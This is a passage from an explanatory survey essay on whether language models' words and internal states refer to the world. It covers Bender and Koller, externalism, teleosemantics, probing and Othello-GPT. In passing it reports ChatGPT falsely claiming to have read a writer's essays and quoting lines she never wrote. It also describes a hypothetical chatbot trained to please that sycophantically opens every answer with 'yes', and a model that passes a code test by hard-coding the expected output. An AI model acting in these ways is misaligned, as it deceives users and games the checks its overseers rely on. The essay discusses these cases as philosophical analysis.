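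The story's prediction about the bear now looks wrong, since chatbots answer questions about bears and catapults sensibly. Bender and Koller expected O to fail because people always have new things to say, so O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a system that can generalize doesn't need to memorize them all. Language models have also learned from far more text than two people's chat, including survival guides.

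The Java case has a similar weakness. Bender and Koller consider the objection that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a program should output for a given input. They reply that a learner could use these only if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. But unit tests are also text to be predicted, and a model that can work out what a program does will predict them better. Text can therefore contain a lot of information about what programs do. This doesn't settle the coconut case, because coconuts, unlike a program's output, can't themselves appear in text.

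Bender and Koller also limit their conclusion to systems trained only to predict text. They allow that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from conversations with a record of whether people understood each other. Most chatbots have gone through post-training, so the argument does not straightforwardly apply to them. The main replies to the argument, however, would apply even to a model that had learned only from text.

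### Meaning as a place in a network

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept gets its meaning from its *conceptual role*, the pattern of relations and inferences that links it to other concepts. They reject the premise that meaning is a relation to something outside language. Someone who understands "widow" knows that a widow has been married and that her spouse has died, and can know this without having met a widow.

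Older examples from philosophy also suggest that meaning is more than reference. "Unicorn" means something although there are no unicorns. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in meaning, which is why astronomers could discover that the morning star is the evening star.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) summarize the reply that models represent a rich set of inferences and similarities among words, and so can use words meaningfully without having perceived what the words refer to. Conceptual roles depend on how a system's internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill therefore argue that we have to examine those states to find out what a model means, because knowing that it learned from text isn't enough to tell us. O might have much of the conceptual role of "coconut" if it has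 worked out that coconuts grow on palms, contain a drink and can be thrown.

The main objection is that relations among words do not determine what the words refer to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a general argument for this in 1981. For example, suppose an island contains only a coconut, a plank and an anchor, and the coconut and the plank float. The table gives the usual interpretation of four words and a perverse one.

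| Word | Usual interpretation | Perverse interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| coconut | the coconut | the anchor |
| plank | the plank | the plank |
| anchor | the anchor | the coconut |
| floats | applies to the coconut and the plank | applies to the anchor and the plank |

"The coconut floats" is true on both the usual interpretation and the perverse one, where "coconut" refers to the anchor and "floats" applies to the anchor. "The anchor floats" is false on both. Every sentence made from these words keeps its truth value, and the same method works with any number of things and words. So even a complete list of true sentences would not determine what the words refer to.

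Nobody thinks that "coconut" refers to anchors, so something must rule out the perverse interpretation. A defender of conceptual roles can say that "floats" is more likely to refer to a natural property, such as floating, than to an odd collection of objects. But this reply relies on something besides the relations among words.

The relations between words may still help an observer find the right interpretation. Bender and Koller mention systems that learn to translate between two languages from separate texts, with no paired sentences. They accept that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, and they would have to say that accurate translation does not require understanding, which they admit may be surprising. An observer might similarly match patterns in text with patterns in photographs, but finding the best match for a word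 is different from explaining why the word already refers to that thing.

### How Luke can talk about Peano

A word may refer to something even if its user has never learned what it refers to. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue on this basis that language models' words may refer too. They imagine that ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the sand shaped like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence as a text message. The ants have said nothing, though someone could read their trail as a sentence. But Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

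All Luke knows about Peano comes from one false sentence he read. If a name referred to whoever best fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's word "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. Saul Kripke used cases like this to argue that a name's reference depends on its history. Roughly, somebody gives a person a name, and others learn it and pass it on. On this view, Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano, whatever Luke believes, because the chain of speakers through which he got the name leads back to Peano.

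Putnam argued for a similar view of words for kinds of things. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both used the word "water" in the same way and believed the same things about it. But the word referred to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, because each community had been using it for a different liquid.

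Putnam also observed that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", she has said something false, so her word "beech" must still refer to beeches. She relies on experts to settle which trees it covers. Externalism is the view that reference depends partly on such facts outside the speaker.

Mandelkern and Linzen use externalism to reject the premise that a model receives only form. The strings in its training text have histories that connect them with things, even if the model can't detect those histories. When A wrote "coconut", her word was already connected with coconuts, and O may have inherited that connection. O's inability to recognize a coconut may not prevent this, since many people talk about beeches without being able to recognize one.

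This reply is compatible with much of the octopus argument. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that Bender and Koller mainly ask whether a model can *learn* how words are related to the world, while they themselves ask whether its words *have* that relation. O's word "coconut" could refer to coconuts even though O can't help anyone build a catapult.

### What it takes to join the chain

A word's history doesn't help the ants refer to anything, because they are not part of the community that uses the word. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she got it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she isn't referring to the emperor when she calls the aardvark.

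Mandelkern and Linzen consider what a model would need to belong to the community. One requirement may be the ability to draw some of the usual inferences. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches still knows that an elm is a tree. Language models should be able to meet this requirement, since relations among words are what they learn best. On this view, grasping a word's conceptual role helps a speaker qualify as a user of the word, while the word's history determines what it refers to.

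It is harder to say what kind of intention reference requires. Luke intends to talk about whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but he refers to Peano, so the intention that matters can't be one based on his beliefs about the person. Speakers also don't have to think "I'm using this name for whoever my community uses it for", because young children can refer without thinking that. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that an implicit intention to go along with the community's use might be what matters. Luke has such an intention, but the ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model could have one, and warn against requiring more of models than of children.

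Training on text makes a model use "Peano" much as people do, but this doesn't show that the model intends anything, since a photocopier also reproduces people's use of the name. A better sign of intention would be a tendency to treat other people's use of a word as the standard for one's own. For example, if someone tells a chatbot that botanists count a certain tree as a beech, it will usually accept the correction. But it could also give that reply by imitating the many people in its training text who defer to experts. To tell whether it is deferring or only imitating deference, we would have to know more about what produces the reply.

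Mandelkern and Linzen end their paper with Izzy, a person isolated from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably say that Izzy has joined our community and that his words refer. The case is good evidence that having only text need not prevent reference. It doesn't help settle questions about intention, because Izzy has a human brain and presumably wants to get out.

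Lederman and Mahowald examine another way a model's words could refer, one that doesn't require the model to belong to the community. On the view they call *bibliotechnism*, a model is like a library, and its text gets its meaning from the text people wrote. They argue that this is true even of *n*-gram models, very simple programs that choose each word based on the few words before it.

New names pose a difficulty for this view. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to rename a real historical figure and describe him. It produced "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died during the Thermidorian Reaction. This is evidently Robespierre, but nobody had called him Marion Starlight before, so the name could not have inherited its reference from earlier uses. If it refers to him, the model seems to have contributed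 something itself, perhaps an intention to refer to Robespierre.

### Meaning without a speaker's intentions

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that a chatbot needs no intentions at all for its sentences to have their ordinary meaning. They start from three claims that can't all be true:

- Chatbots' outputs are meaningful.
- Outputs are meaningful only if the chatbot has communicative intentions.
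- Chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" deny that the models' outputs are meaningful. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever instead hold that ChatGPT has intentions and is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They rely partly on how compelling this impression remains in long conversations. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, reply that better conversation may simply strengthen the illusion. Stone and Stojnić argue that meaning does not require intentions, even for people.

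A sentence can mean something that its speaker didn't mean. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but by mistake she says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." Her answer is false, because "rats" still means rats even though she didn't intend to say it. Or suppose a doctor sends a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm", which he intended for his child. If the nurse then tests a patient at four, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions.

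Stone and Stojnić instead use how speech works to decide which word someone has produced. People select words from a mental store through a largely unconscious process. On their account, the word someone has produced depends on which stored word this process selects and where that word came from. For example, the "racket" used in tennis goes back to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the "racket" that means noise began as an imitation of a sound.

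A language model also learns to separate the two uses of "racket". During training, its vectors for "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" move away from those for "racket" near "din" and "banging". When the trained model produces "racket", one of these patterns is usually active, and that pattern has a history in human speech. By contrast, nothing selects between the two uses when a wave happens to leave the shape of the word in the sand. Stone and Stojnić compare the model to a chess program, whose moves count as chess moves even though it lacks any intention to follow the rules.

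Pronouns seem to be a problem for this view, because their reference changes from one occasion to the next. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence lists what people did to Stanley. Many philosophers think the speaker's intention determines the reference, but Stone and Stojnić think linguistic rules do. They cite the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear this as a mistake about Reagan, and still hear it that way even if the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher. If intentions determined reference, her explanation should make the sentence sound fine. The example is persuasive, but it is only one kind of sentence, and their position requires similar rules for all other words whose reference depends on context.

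Stone and Stojnić also deny that "Marion Starlight" needs an intention behind it to refer to someone. If a friend playing the same renaming game has Paul Barras, another revolutionary, in mind but misremembers the history and describes Robespierre, they say the friend's text is still about Robespierre. The case differs from that of Luke, who refers to Peano although his description fits Gödel, because Luke inherited a name that already belonged to somebody. The friend is introducing a new name, and readers have only the description to tell them whom it refers to.

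The slips of the tongue don't prove quite as much as Stone and Stojnić need them to. The quiz contestant made her mistake while trying to say something in a language she speaks. Her case shows that a word can have a meaning its speaker didn't intend on that occasion, but not that words would keep their meanings in a system that never intended anything.

The better support for their view comes from how people criticize chatbots. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It wrote "I am actually reading them—every word", and then quoted lines she had not written. It had not retrieved her essays. If its sentences had no meaning, we could say they misled her, but not that they were false.

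The same goes for sentences that models produce about themselves. If Stone and Stojnić are right, "I believe that Paris is in France" is false when it comes from a chatbot that has no such belief.

Stone and Stojnić's reasons for doubting that chatbots have intentions are less secure. They argue that post-training rewards texts that people like, whatever those texts say. A chatbot that has learned to please might begin every answer with "yes", so that when asked "Which is right, P or Q? I think it's P", it would answer "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right. But how a system was rewarded doesn't settle how it works inside. Natural selection favored ancestors who left offspring, and it produced people with intentions. Stone and Stojnić say only that chatbots may well lack intentions, and their account of meaning doesn't depend on that claim.

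### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that language models avoid the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, because they use text whose words people have already grounded. Floridi and Taddeo had earlier objected that the designers of Steels's robots supplied the meaning in advance.

They compare two routes from a person's question to a claim about the world. On the human route, she consults and interprets what people have written, and she can check some things herself, for example by looking out of the window. On the model's route, she writes a prompt and interprets the model's output. The model can't observe the world itself, and its apparent grasp of the world comes from the experience and practices of the people who wrote its training text.

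They use this comparison to define when a model's answer is sound. Let h be the person's situation, including what she knows and wants to find out. P_human(h) is the set of claims that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable sources in that situation, and P_AI(h) is the set of claims that a reader would take the model's output to make. The answer is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

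that is, if the output makes no claim that the sources don't support. Suppose the sources say that snow is white, that it is cold and that it melts. An output that says snow is white and cold is sound. One that says it is white and warm is not, and "snow is warm" counts as a hallucination.

A guess that no source supports is a hallucination in this sense, even if it is true. If the best available sources contained the mistake that Luke read about Peano, a model that repeated it would be wrong without hallucinating.

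People can also send the same prompt from different situations, as when one person asking about "the bank" means the river and another means the building. An answer that is safe for both of them can contain only claims that belong to both sets:

P_human(h₁) ∩ P_human(h₂).

The wording of the prompt doesn't reveal which situation the person is in, so the model has to work with less than she knows.

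Much of the apparent disagreement between Floridi and colleagues and Stone and Stojnić comes from how they use words. Both groups trace the meaning of a model's output to human use of language, and neither claims that the model understands anything. Floridi and colleagues class the model's outputs as "content", which they define as well formed and meaningful. When they deny that the model has solved the grounding problem, they are talking about the system's access to the world, whereas Stone and Stojnić are talking about the sentences it produces. A sentence could have its ordinary meaning even if the system that produced it had no access of its own to the world.

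Floridi and colleagues do disagree with Stone and Stojnić about what gives a particular output its meaning. Floridi and colleagues think the user assigns a claim to the output when she interprets it, while Stone and Stojnić think the words and the rules of the language determine the claim, so a user who interprets it differently has misunderstood.

They also disagree about whether borrowed meaning is second-rate. Floridi and colleagues stress that the model has no unmediated access to the world. But Luke has no unmediated access to Peano either, and he can still say false things about him. They could answer that Luke has seen and touched many other things, which is the kind of start Harnad requires for learning from a dictionary. The dispute then depends on whether a system must experience some things directly before it can inherit reference to others. Floridi and colleagues' diagram shows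 where the model lacks experience, but it doesn't show that reference requires experience.

### How a model tells Paris from Paris

The history of "Paris" may connect a model's word with a city, but it doesn't explain how the model gives sensible answers about Paris, France, in one conversation and Paris, Texas, in another. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) accepts the externalist account and tries to explain this as well. He proposes that we think of reference as a *referential profile* rather than a single line from a word to a thing.

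A profile is a structured set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings, social uses and habits of correction that together direct an expression, or a whole conversation, towards something. A person's profile for the Golden Gate Bridge might include the wind she felt while walking across it. A model's profile can include only the traces of such walks in text. Training stores these traces in the model's parameters. Each profile is spread over many parameters and may share them with other profiles. The surrounding text then determines which parts of a profile become active. If the text mentions Texas, for example, the Eiffel Tower should become less relevant to "Paris".

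As evidence, Rhee cites research that found patterns inside models corresponding to particular entities. He calls this evidence indirect and claims only that models may have a derivative form of reference, which depends on human language and differs from how people refer.

Profiles are a plausible account of how a model keeps track of what a conversation is about. They don't replace the externalist chain, because a profile built only from relations among words could be reinterpreted in the same perverse way as the coconut and the anchor. Rhee also argues that we judge whether other people refer to something by how they use words, draw distinctions and accept corrections, since we can't look into their minds. This is true, but how we tell whether someone refers is a separate question from what reference is. For example, Luke refers to Peano even though he would do very badly in a conversation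 about him.

### "The bridge is closed"

Suppose a driver asks a text-only model whether she can cross Mill Bridge. The model has no traffic reports, but similar questions in its training text often came before news of a closure, so it outputs "The bridge is closed," although the bridge is open. The table shows what each position implies about the model's sentence.

| Position | Is the sentence about Mill Bridge? | Why? |
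|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | Only as the driver interprets it | The model has no communicative intent and hasn't learned what "bridge" refers to |
| Piantadosi and Hill | It is meaningful, but relations alone don't settle what it refers to | The model connects "closed" with detours and being unable to cross |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Yes, if the model belongs to the community of speakers | The words have a history of use for bridges |
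| Stone and Stojnić | Yes, and it is false | The model selected English words, and the driver's question made Mill Bridge the topic |
| Floridi and colleagues | Yes, when the driver interprets it that way | The words come from text that people grounded, but no reliable source supports the claim |
| Rhee | Yes, in a derivative way | The conversation activates a profile that the model learned from human language |

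Some of these verdicts differ less than they seem to. Bender and Koller use "meaning" for the relation between words and what someone is trying to communicate, and Stone and Stojnić can agree that the model wasn't trying to tell the driver anything. Bender and Koller accept that the octopus's messages have a standing meaning in English, so they could agree that the standing meaning of the model's sentence is that a bridge is closed.

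Other differences would remain even if everyone used "meaning" in the same way. Suppose the driver wrongly takes the answer to be about a second bridge, which really is closed. On Stone and Stojnić's view, the model's sentence is still about Mill Bridge and still false. Floridi and colleagues would assess the claim she took from it, which is true. Mandelkern and Linzen would first ask whether the model has even an implicit intention to use "bridge" as other people do, which Stone and Stojnić think is irrelevant.

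The externalist argument also applies more easily to the model's words than to its internal states. The word "bridge" has a public history that leads back to bridges, but the pattern of numbers active in the model when it produced the word was never passed from one speaker to another. If that pattern is also about bridges, something other than such a history must explain why.

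## Whether training makes a model's internal states track the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can connect the patterns of numbers inside a language model with the world. Their paper, which circulated as a draft from 2023 and appeared in a journal in February 2026, applies teleosemantics to the internal states of neural networks. Teleosemantics explains, for example, what a vervet monkey's alarm call means in terms of what such calls did for earlier vervets.

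### Two conditions

On their account, an internal state has referential grounding if it meets two conditions:

1. It carries information about something in the world.
2. Evolution, learning or training favoured the state because it carried that information.

The first condition is easy to meet, because every effect carries some information about its cause. The second is stricter, because a process can favour a state for the information it carries only if the system uses that information.

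The second condition also explains how a state can be wrong. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution favoured them because detecting edges helps animals with tasks such as finding food. In an illusion called Kanizsa's triangle, these neurons can respond where there is no edge. They then misrepresent the scene, because evolution favoured them for responding to real edges.

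Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that a language model's internal states can be about things in the world, but not that the model understands those things, just as a neuron can detect edges without understanding them. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks why such states matter if they aren't evidence of understanding. One answer is that they make error possible. A model with no internal state about Rome couldn't have true or false beliefs about the city.

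### Where a model puts Rome

Rome is slightly further north than New York, though many people would guess the opposite. Suppose a language model has an internal state that varies with latitude, so that its value is highest when the model processes "Oslo", lower for "Rome" and lowest for "Cairo".

The state meets the first condition indirectly, through training text that derives from people who had been to Rome or measured its position. If Rome were where Tunis is, guidebooks would give different distances and temperatures, and training would have produced a different state. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with enriched uranium, which most people can think about without ever having encountered it.

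The second condition is harder to meet for a model that has only learned to predict text. The penalty for each prediction is −log₂ P bits, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text reads "Rome is north of Naples" and the model gave "north" a probability of 1/4, the penalty is 2 bits. If it gave 1/2, the penalty is 1 bit. The penalty is calculated from that probability alone, without reference to where the cities are.

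Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that predicting text well can depend on tracking what the text is about, because there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. For example, a model could memorize which city is further north in each of the 499,500 pairs that a thousand cities form, or it could store a thousand latitudes and compare them. Comparing latitudes takes much less storage and works for pairs that the text never mentions, so training should favour it. Training would then preserve the latitudes because they match where the cities are.

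They expect this argument to hold only in limited domains, where the text gives a clear enough learning signal. They also suggest that something similar can happen within a single prompt. If a prompt lists a few colour words with their amounts of red, green and blue, a model may infer the task and output 0, 100, 100 for "cyan". Whether those numbers are right depends on the colour. But the model's parameters don't change as it does this, and it is a stretch to call the choice of one temporary pattern over another a history of selection.

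Their more confident argument concerns preference training. Suppose judges see two answers, "Rome is further north than New York" (T) and "Rome is further south than New York" (F), and always prefer the true one. A common method called direct preference optimization then adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −ln σ( β [ ln (p(T) / p₀(T)) − ln (p(F) / p₀(F)) ] ).

Here p is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, p₀ is the probability it assigned before this training, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The number β controls how closely the model stays to its earlier behaviour. At the start p equals p₀, so the expression in square brackets is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. With β = 1, if the true answer becomes twice as likely and the false one half as likely, the expression becomes ln 4, σ(ln 4) is 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22.

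The world affects this calculation only when somebody decides which answer counts as T. If the facts determine that decision, states help reduce the loss when they place Rome correctly but not when they misplace it. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that training gives such states the function of tracking the facts. A model can still make mistakes, just as an edge detector can.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that preference training is fairly marginal. Models were already impressive before it, so it would be odd if it made the difference between having meaning and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and being about something are separate matters, and that many simple animals have meaningful internal states. The reply is fair, but the latitude state may well have existed before preference training began. In that case, the training could at most have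 preserved it, much as selection keeps hearts working long after they first evolved. To tell whether it did, we would need to know whether the training would have changed the state if the state had put Rome in the wrong place.

Because grounding depends on history on this account, two identical models can differ in grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting parameters happen to match a fully trained model's exactly. It would give the same answers about Rome, but its states would not be about Rome, just as the alarm calls of a vervet created by lightning in a swamp would be meaningless. They add that even brief further training would begin to give the states a function. If this account is right, nobody can establish grounding by examining a model's parameters alone.

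### Cameras and robot bodies

By the same reasoning, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They are unnecessary if training on text can meet both conditions, and insufficient because a system can have a camera or a body without any training that favours states for tracking what is in front of it.

One of their examples is CLIP, a model that learns which pictures and captions belong together. They doubt that this grounds its states in dogs, since the only standard of success is matching pictures to captions correctly. This is hard to reconcile with what they say about text. A caption usually mentions a dog because a dog was in front of the camera, so a state that tracks dogs should help CLIP find the match, just as a state that tracks latitude should help a language model predict sentences about cities. If the argument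 works for predicting text in limited domains, it should also work for some pictures.

Their example of a language model with a body is SayCan, a 2022 system in which the model breaks an instruction into steps and a separate controller moves a robot. The results of the robot's movements never change the language model, so the robot adds nothing to any grounding the model already had. Harnad would agree about this case, since he thinks attaching sensors to a finished language model doesn't help.

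They disagree about systems such as RT-2, Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, whose developers start from a model trained on text or images and train it further on robot actions. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, this training favours some internal states because they help the robot bring about the right result. Much of the training consists of imitating recorded demonstrations, however, which makes the case a little less direct than it sounds. During imitation, the model succeeds by reproducing a movement that once picked up a cup, whether or not it picks up a cup itself. But the demonstrators did pick up cups, and a model that reproduces their movements in a new kitchen has to register where the cup is.

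### Reading a board position out of a network

To find out whether a model carries a piece of information, researchers often train a *probe*, a simple classifier or formula that takes the model's internal activations as input. A probe for latitude might calculate

predicted latitude = w · h + b,

where h is the list of activations when the model processes a city's name, and w and b are numbers chosen to fit cities whose latitudes are known. The researchers then try the probe on other cities.

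In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that the activations of Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta, carried information about where and when things were. Probes fitted to the activations could estimate the latitude and longitude of places left out of the fitting, and similar probes could estimate when historical figures had died and when artworks had come out.

A probe's ability to read a city's latitude from a model's internal states isn't enough to show that the model uses latitude. Text about Oslo mentions snow more often than text about Cairo does, and text about Cairo mentions deserts more often. A model could have separate states for snow, deserts, olive trees and winter darkness, and the probe could combine them into a latitude even if nothing in the model does.

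Researchers can test whether a model uses the supposed latitude state by changing it while the model is running and checking the output. If raising its value for Rome makes the model write that Rome is colder than Paris and close to Denmark, the model relies on it. If the answers stay the same, the probe has found information that the model doesn't use to produce them.

The best-known early example of such a test is Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players place discs on a board, and each move can flip several of the opponent's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could nevertheless use probes to read which discs were where from the network's internal states. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found, as Coelho Mollo and Millière report, that the network represented each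 square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move. When Nanda's team switched a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the network, its predictions changed to match the altered board.

Othello-GPT meets both conditions about as clearly as any network does. Its internal states carry information about the board, the network uses them, and training would have favoured them because they help to predict legal moves. They also don't match the categories a spectator would use, black and white. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that the content of language models' states matches human concepts poorly or not at all.

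But the list of moves in an Othello game completely determines the position of every disc. In one version of the experiment, a program generated the games by picking legal moves at random, so no physical board ever existed. Rome's location, however, doesn't depend on what people write about it, and every guidebook could get it wrong in the same way. Othello-GPT shows that predicting sequences can produce a usable model of what generated them, but it doesn't show what happens when the text and the world disagree.

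In work reported in 2026, Michael Lepori and colleagues at Brown University tested whether language models distinguish improbable events from impossible ones. A person could wash a car with a toothbrush but not with a flame. Sentences describing either event are rare in text, so rarity alone is not a good guide to which could happen. The team averaged a model's activations for sentences of one kind, subtracted the average for another kind, and used the resulting vector to sort new sentences. These vectors separated the kinds more reliably than earlier tests had suggested models could, and they also helped to predict how people would classify individual events. Like a latitude probe, a vector that sorts sentences well shows that the information is present, but further tests are needed to show what the model does with it.

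### How a scene comes to predict a word

Most of this research examined models after training. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch to see how a connection between a scene and a word develops.

They used transcripts of adults talking with young children, which include notes on what was happening, such as "takes book from mother". They gave every word two unrelated code numbers, one for notes and one for speech. To the model, "book" in a note and "book" in speech were as different as "book" and "giraffe", so it had to learn any connection between them.

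The test used 100 common nouns. In one condition, the scene contained the matching word: a child asked for a new book and then said "I love this", and the team measured how strongly the model expected the spoken word "book" next. In the other, the scene mentioned something else, such as a toy. The measure was surprisal, which is −log P for the target word. The gain from the matching scene is

G = average of [surprisal with a mismatched scene − surprisal with the matching scene].

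Suppose the model gives "book" a probability of 0.2 after the matching scene and 0.05 after a mismatched one. The surprisals are 2.32 and 4.32 bits, so the gain is 2 bits. For each noun, the team averaged the gain over ten sentence templates and the 99 other nouns. It repeated the training five times with different random starting points.

A matching scene consistently made the spoken word easier to predict, and the words' tendency to occur together could not fully explain the effect. To find out how this happened, Wu and colleagues examined transformers, the type of network used in most current language models. A transformer processes text in a series of layers, each containing *attention heads*, which bring information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is making its prediction. A few heads, mostly in the middle layers, carried information from the scene to the prediction.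 For example, after a scene in which a child painted a picture of a horse, followed by the spoken words "my favorite animal is the", one head in the seventh layer linked the horse in the scene to the next word.

The results were similar when the team replaced the written notes with photographs, which a network trained only on images had turned into vectors. They were also similar in Mamba-2, a newer, non-transformer network. But an older type of network, called an LSTM, did not learn the connection. An LSTM processes its input from left to right and compresses everything so far into one running summary. Wu and colleagues attribute its failure to this compression and to its inability to look up an earlier item by its content. Mamba-2 also keeps a running summary of limited size, so compression can't be the whole explanation.

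The experiment shows in detail how a model can use one kind of input to predict another without being told which items go together. It is weaker evidence about reference. In the main version, the "environment" was a transcriber's written notes, so the model connected words with words. The photographs are closer to the world, but connecting a picture's vector with a word is what Coelho Mollo and Millière call sensorimotor grounding. To show that the word "horse" refers to horses, we would still have to show that training favoured the model's states because they tracked horses.

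### What training rewards

Critics of the second condition say that training rewards something other than the truth. Cojocariu, for example, says it selects for acceptable language. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, distinguish a state that merely matches the facts from one that a system acquired because matching them led to success. They accept that language models match well on language tasks, but argue that without interaction with the world, training hasn't selected the models' states for success on tasks in the world, such as picking up the red mug to the left of a bowl.

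Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a world task. Saying where Rome is doesn't involve an object like the mug, but whether the answer is right depends on where Rome is. The harder problem for Coelho Mollo and Millière is that training can reward a wrong answer. The table shows how different kinds of training would affect the latitude state.

| Training | What earns the reward | When a wrong latitude for Rome could win |
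|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Expecting the next token | When the writer was mistaken |
| Judges answering from memory | Giving the answer judges prefer | When the judges share the common mistake |
| Judges with an atlas | Giving the answer the atlas supports | When the atlas is wrong or a judge misreads it |

Judges who rely on memory would often prefer the wrong answer, that Rome is south of New York. The model would then get more reward if its internal states tracked the judges' beliefs than if they tracked Rome's actual location. The best-known method of preference training adds a step between the judges and the model. Developers first train a second network to predict the judges' preferences, then train the model to produce answers that this network rates highly.

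The question of whether a model's state tracks where Rome is or what judges accept resembles the dispute over whether a vervet's call means "eagle" or "danger above". If we follow Millikan and look for what explains success, "what judges accept" explains all the rewards, while "where Rome is" explains only the rewards for true answers. When the judges use an atlas, the two descriptions nearly always agree, and Rome's position explains the atlas's entry. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument is therefore strongest where somebody checks answers carefully, and they limit it to subjects where training has emphasized accuracy. On topics that judges can't check, it gives little reason to think that a model's states track anything beyond people's opinions.

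Text prediction is more complicated because the text contains errors. A model may need to expect a pupil's mistake about Rome's latitude to predict the pupil's essay, but it needs the correct latitude to predict an airline timetable or a weather record. A good predictor might therefore have one state for where Rome is and others for where different kinds of writers believe it is. Errors in the text don't show that the latitude state tracks opinion, since a model that confused Rome's actual location with writers' beliefs about it would predict both kinds of text worse.

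Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, objects that the second condition is too easy to meet. Engineers also adjust simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour, and in both cases people judge the success. A defender of teleosemantics can accept that such a controller represents temperature in a very limited way, much as a neuron represents an edge. The comparison shows how modest the claim about language models is.

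### Programs that run

Developers now also train models on tasks that don't need a human judge. A model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the training rewards the model if the program passes a set of tests. The reward depends on what the program does, rather than on how likely its text is or whether a rater likes it. Internal states that track what a line of code does will help the model succeed, which makes this a good case for the second condition.

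The argument applies to the world outside computers only when the tests depend on that world. Most tests check things like whether a list is in the right order. Suppose the task is to calculate the distance between Rome and New York, and the test accepts only answers close to 6,900 kilometres. A model that has to supply the coordinates itself will fail if it puts Rome far from its true position, so the reward depends partly on where Rome is. But that dependence runs through a figure someone entered in the test, and if the figure is wrong, training will teach the model to give a wrong answer. A model could also pass by writing a program that just prints "6,900", and training would then favour states that track the test rather than Rome's position.

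Tools vary in the same way. A search engine returns more text, while an order for a train ticket either produces a valid ticket or doesn't. If training rewards a model for tickets that work, its states for stations and departure times have to match the actual railway. This seems to meet the second condition as well as a robot's training does, without requiring a body.

Training on executed code also differs from running code during a conversation. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) describes a model that writes a function, runs it, reads the error message and fixes the mistake. The error message leads to a corrected answer but normally doesn't change the model's parameters, so it adds nothing to the history that gives the model's states their functions. Training can give a state its function without keeping it up to date. A model's state for Mill Bridge may be about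 the bridge because training favoured it for tracking the bridge, but if the bridge closes today, the state won't change unless the news reaches the model. Reynolds argues that grounding doesn't solve this problem, since a state can be about something even when there is currently no way to correct it.

He also predicts that different additions will help with different tasks. Retrieving documents should help where a model lacks records, and training on human preferences should make conversation smoother before it makes answers more accurate. If preference training improved both equally from the start, that would be evidence against his account and for the view that raters reward accuracy more than he supposes.

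Tools also make it less clear what has the content. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether it belongs to the language model, to a part that makes plans, or to the whole system over time. A chatbot that can consult an atlas could give the right latitude for Rome even if the language model's internal state was wrong. A probe of the model would then be a poor guide to what the chatbot says.

### When the patterns match

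Another account, which doesn't rely on selection, holds that a model's states are about the world because the relations among them match relations among things in the world, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews evidence that networks trained separately on text, images and sound arrange things in similar patterns, and that recordings of brain activity show similar patterns too. If "wolf" is close to "dog" and far from "lorry" in a text model, a vision model tends to place pictures of wolves close to pictures of dogs and far from pictures of lorries.

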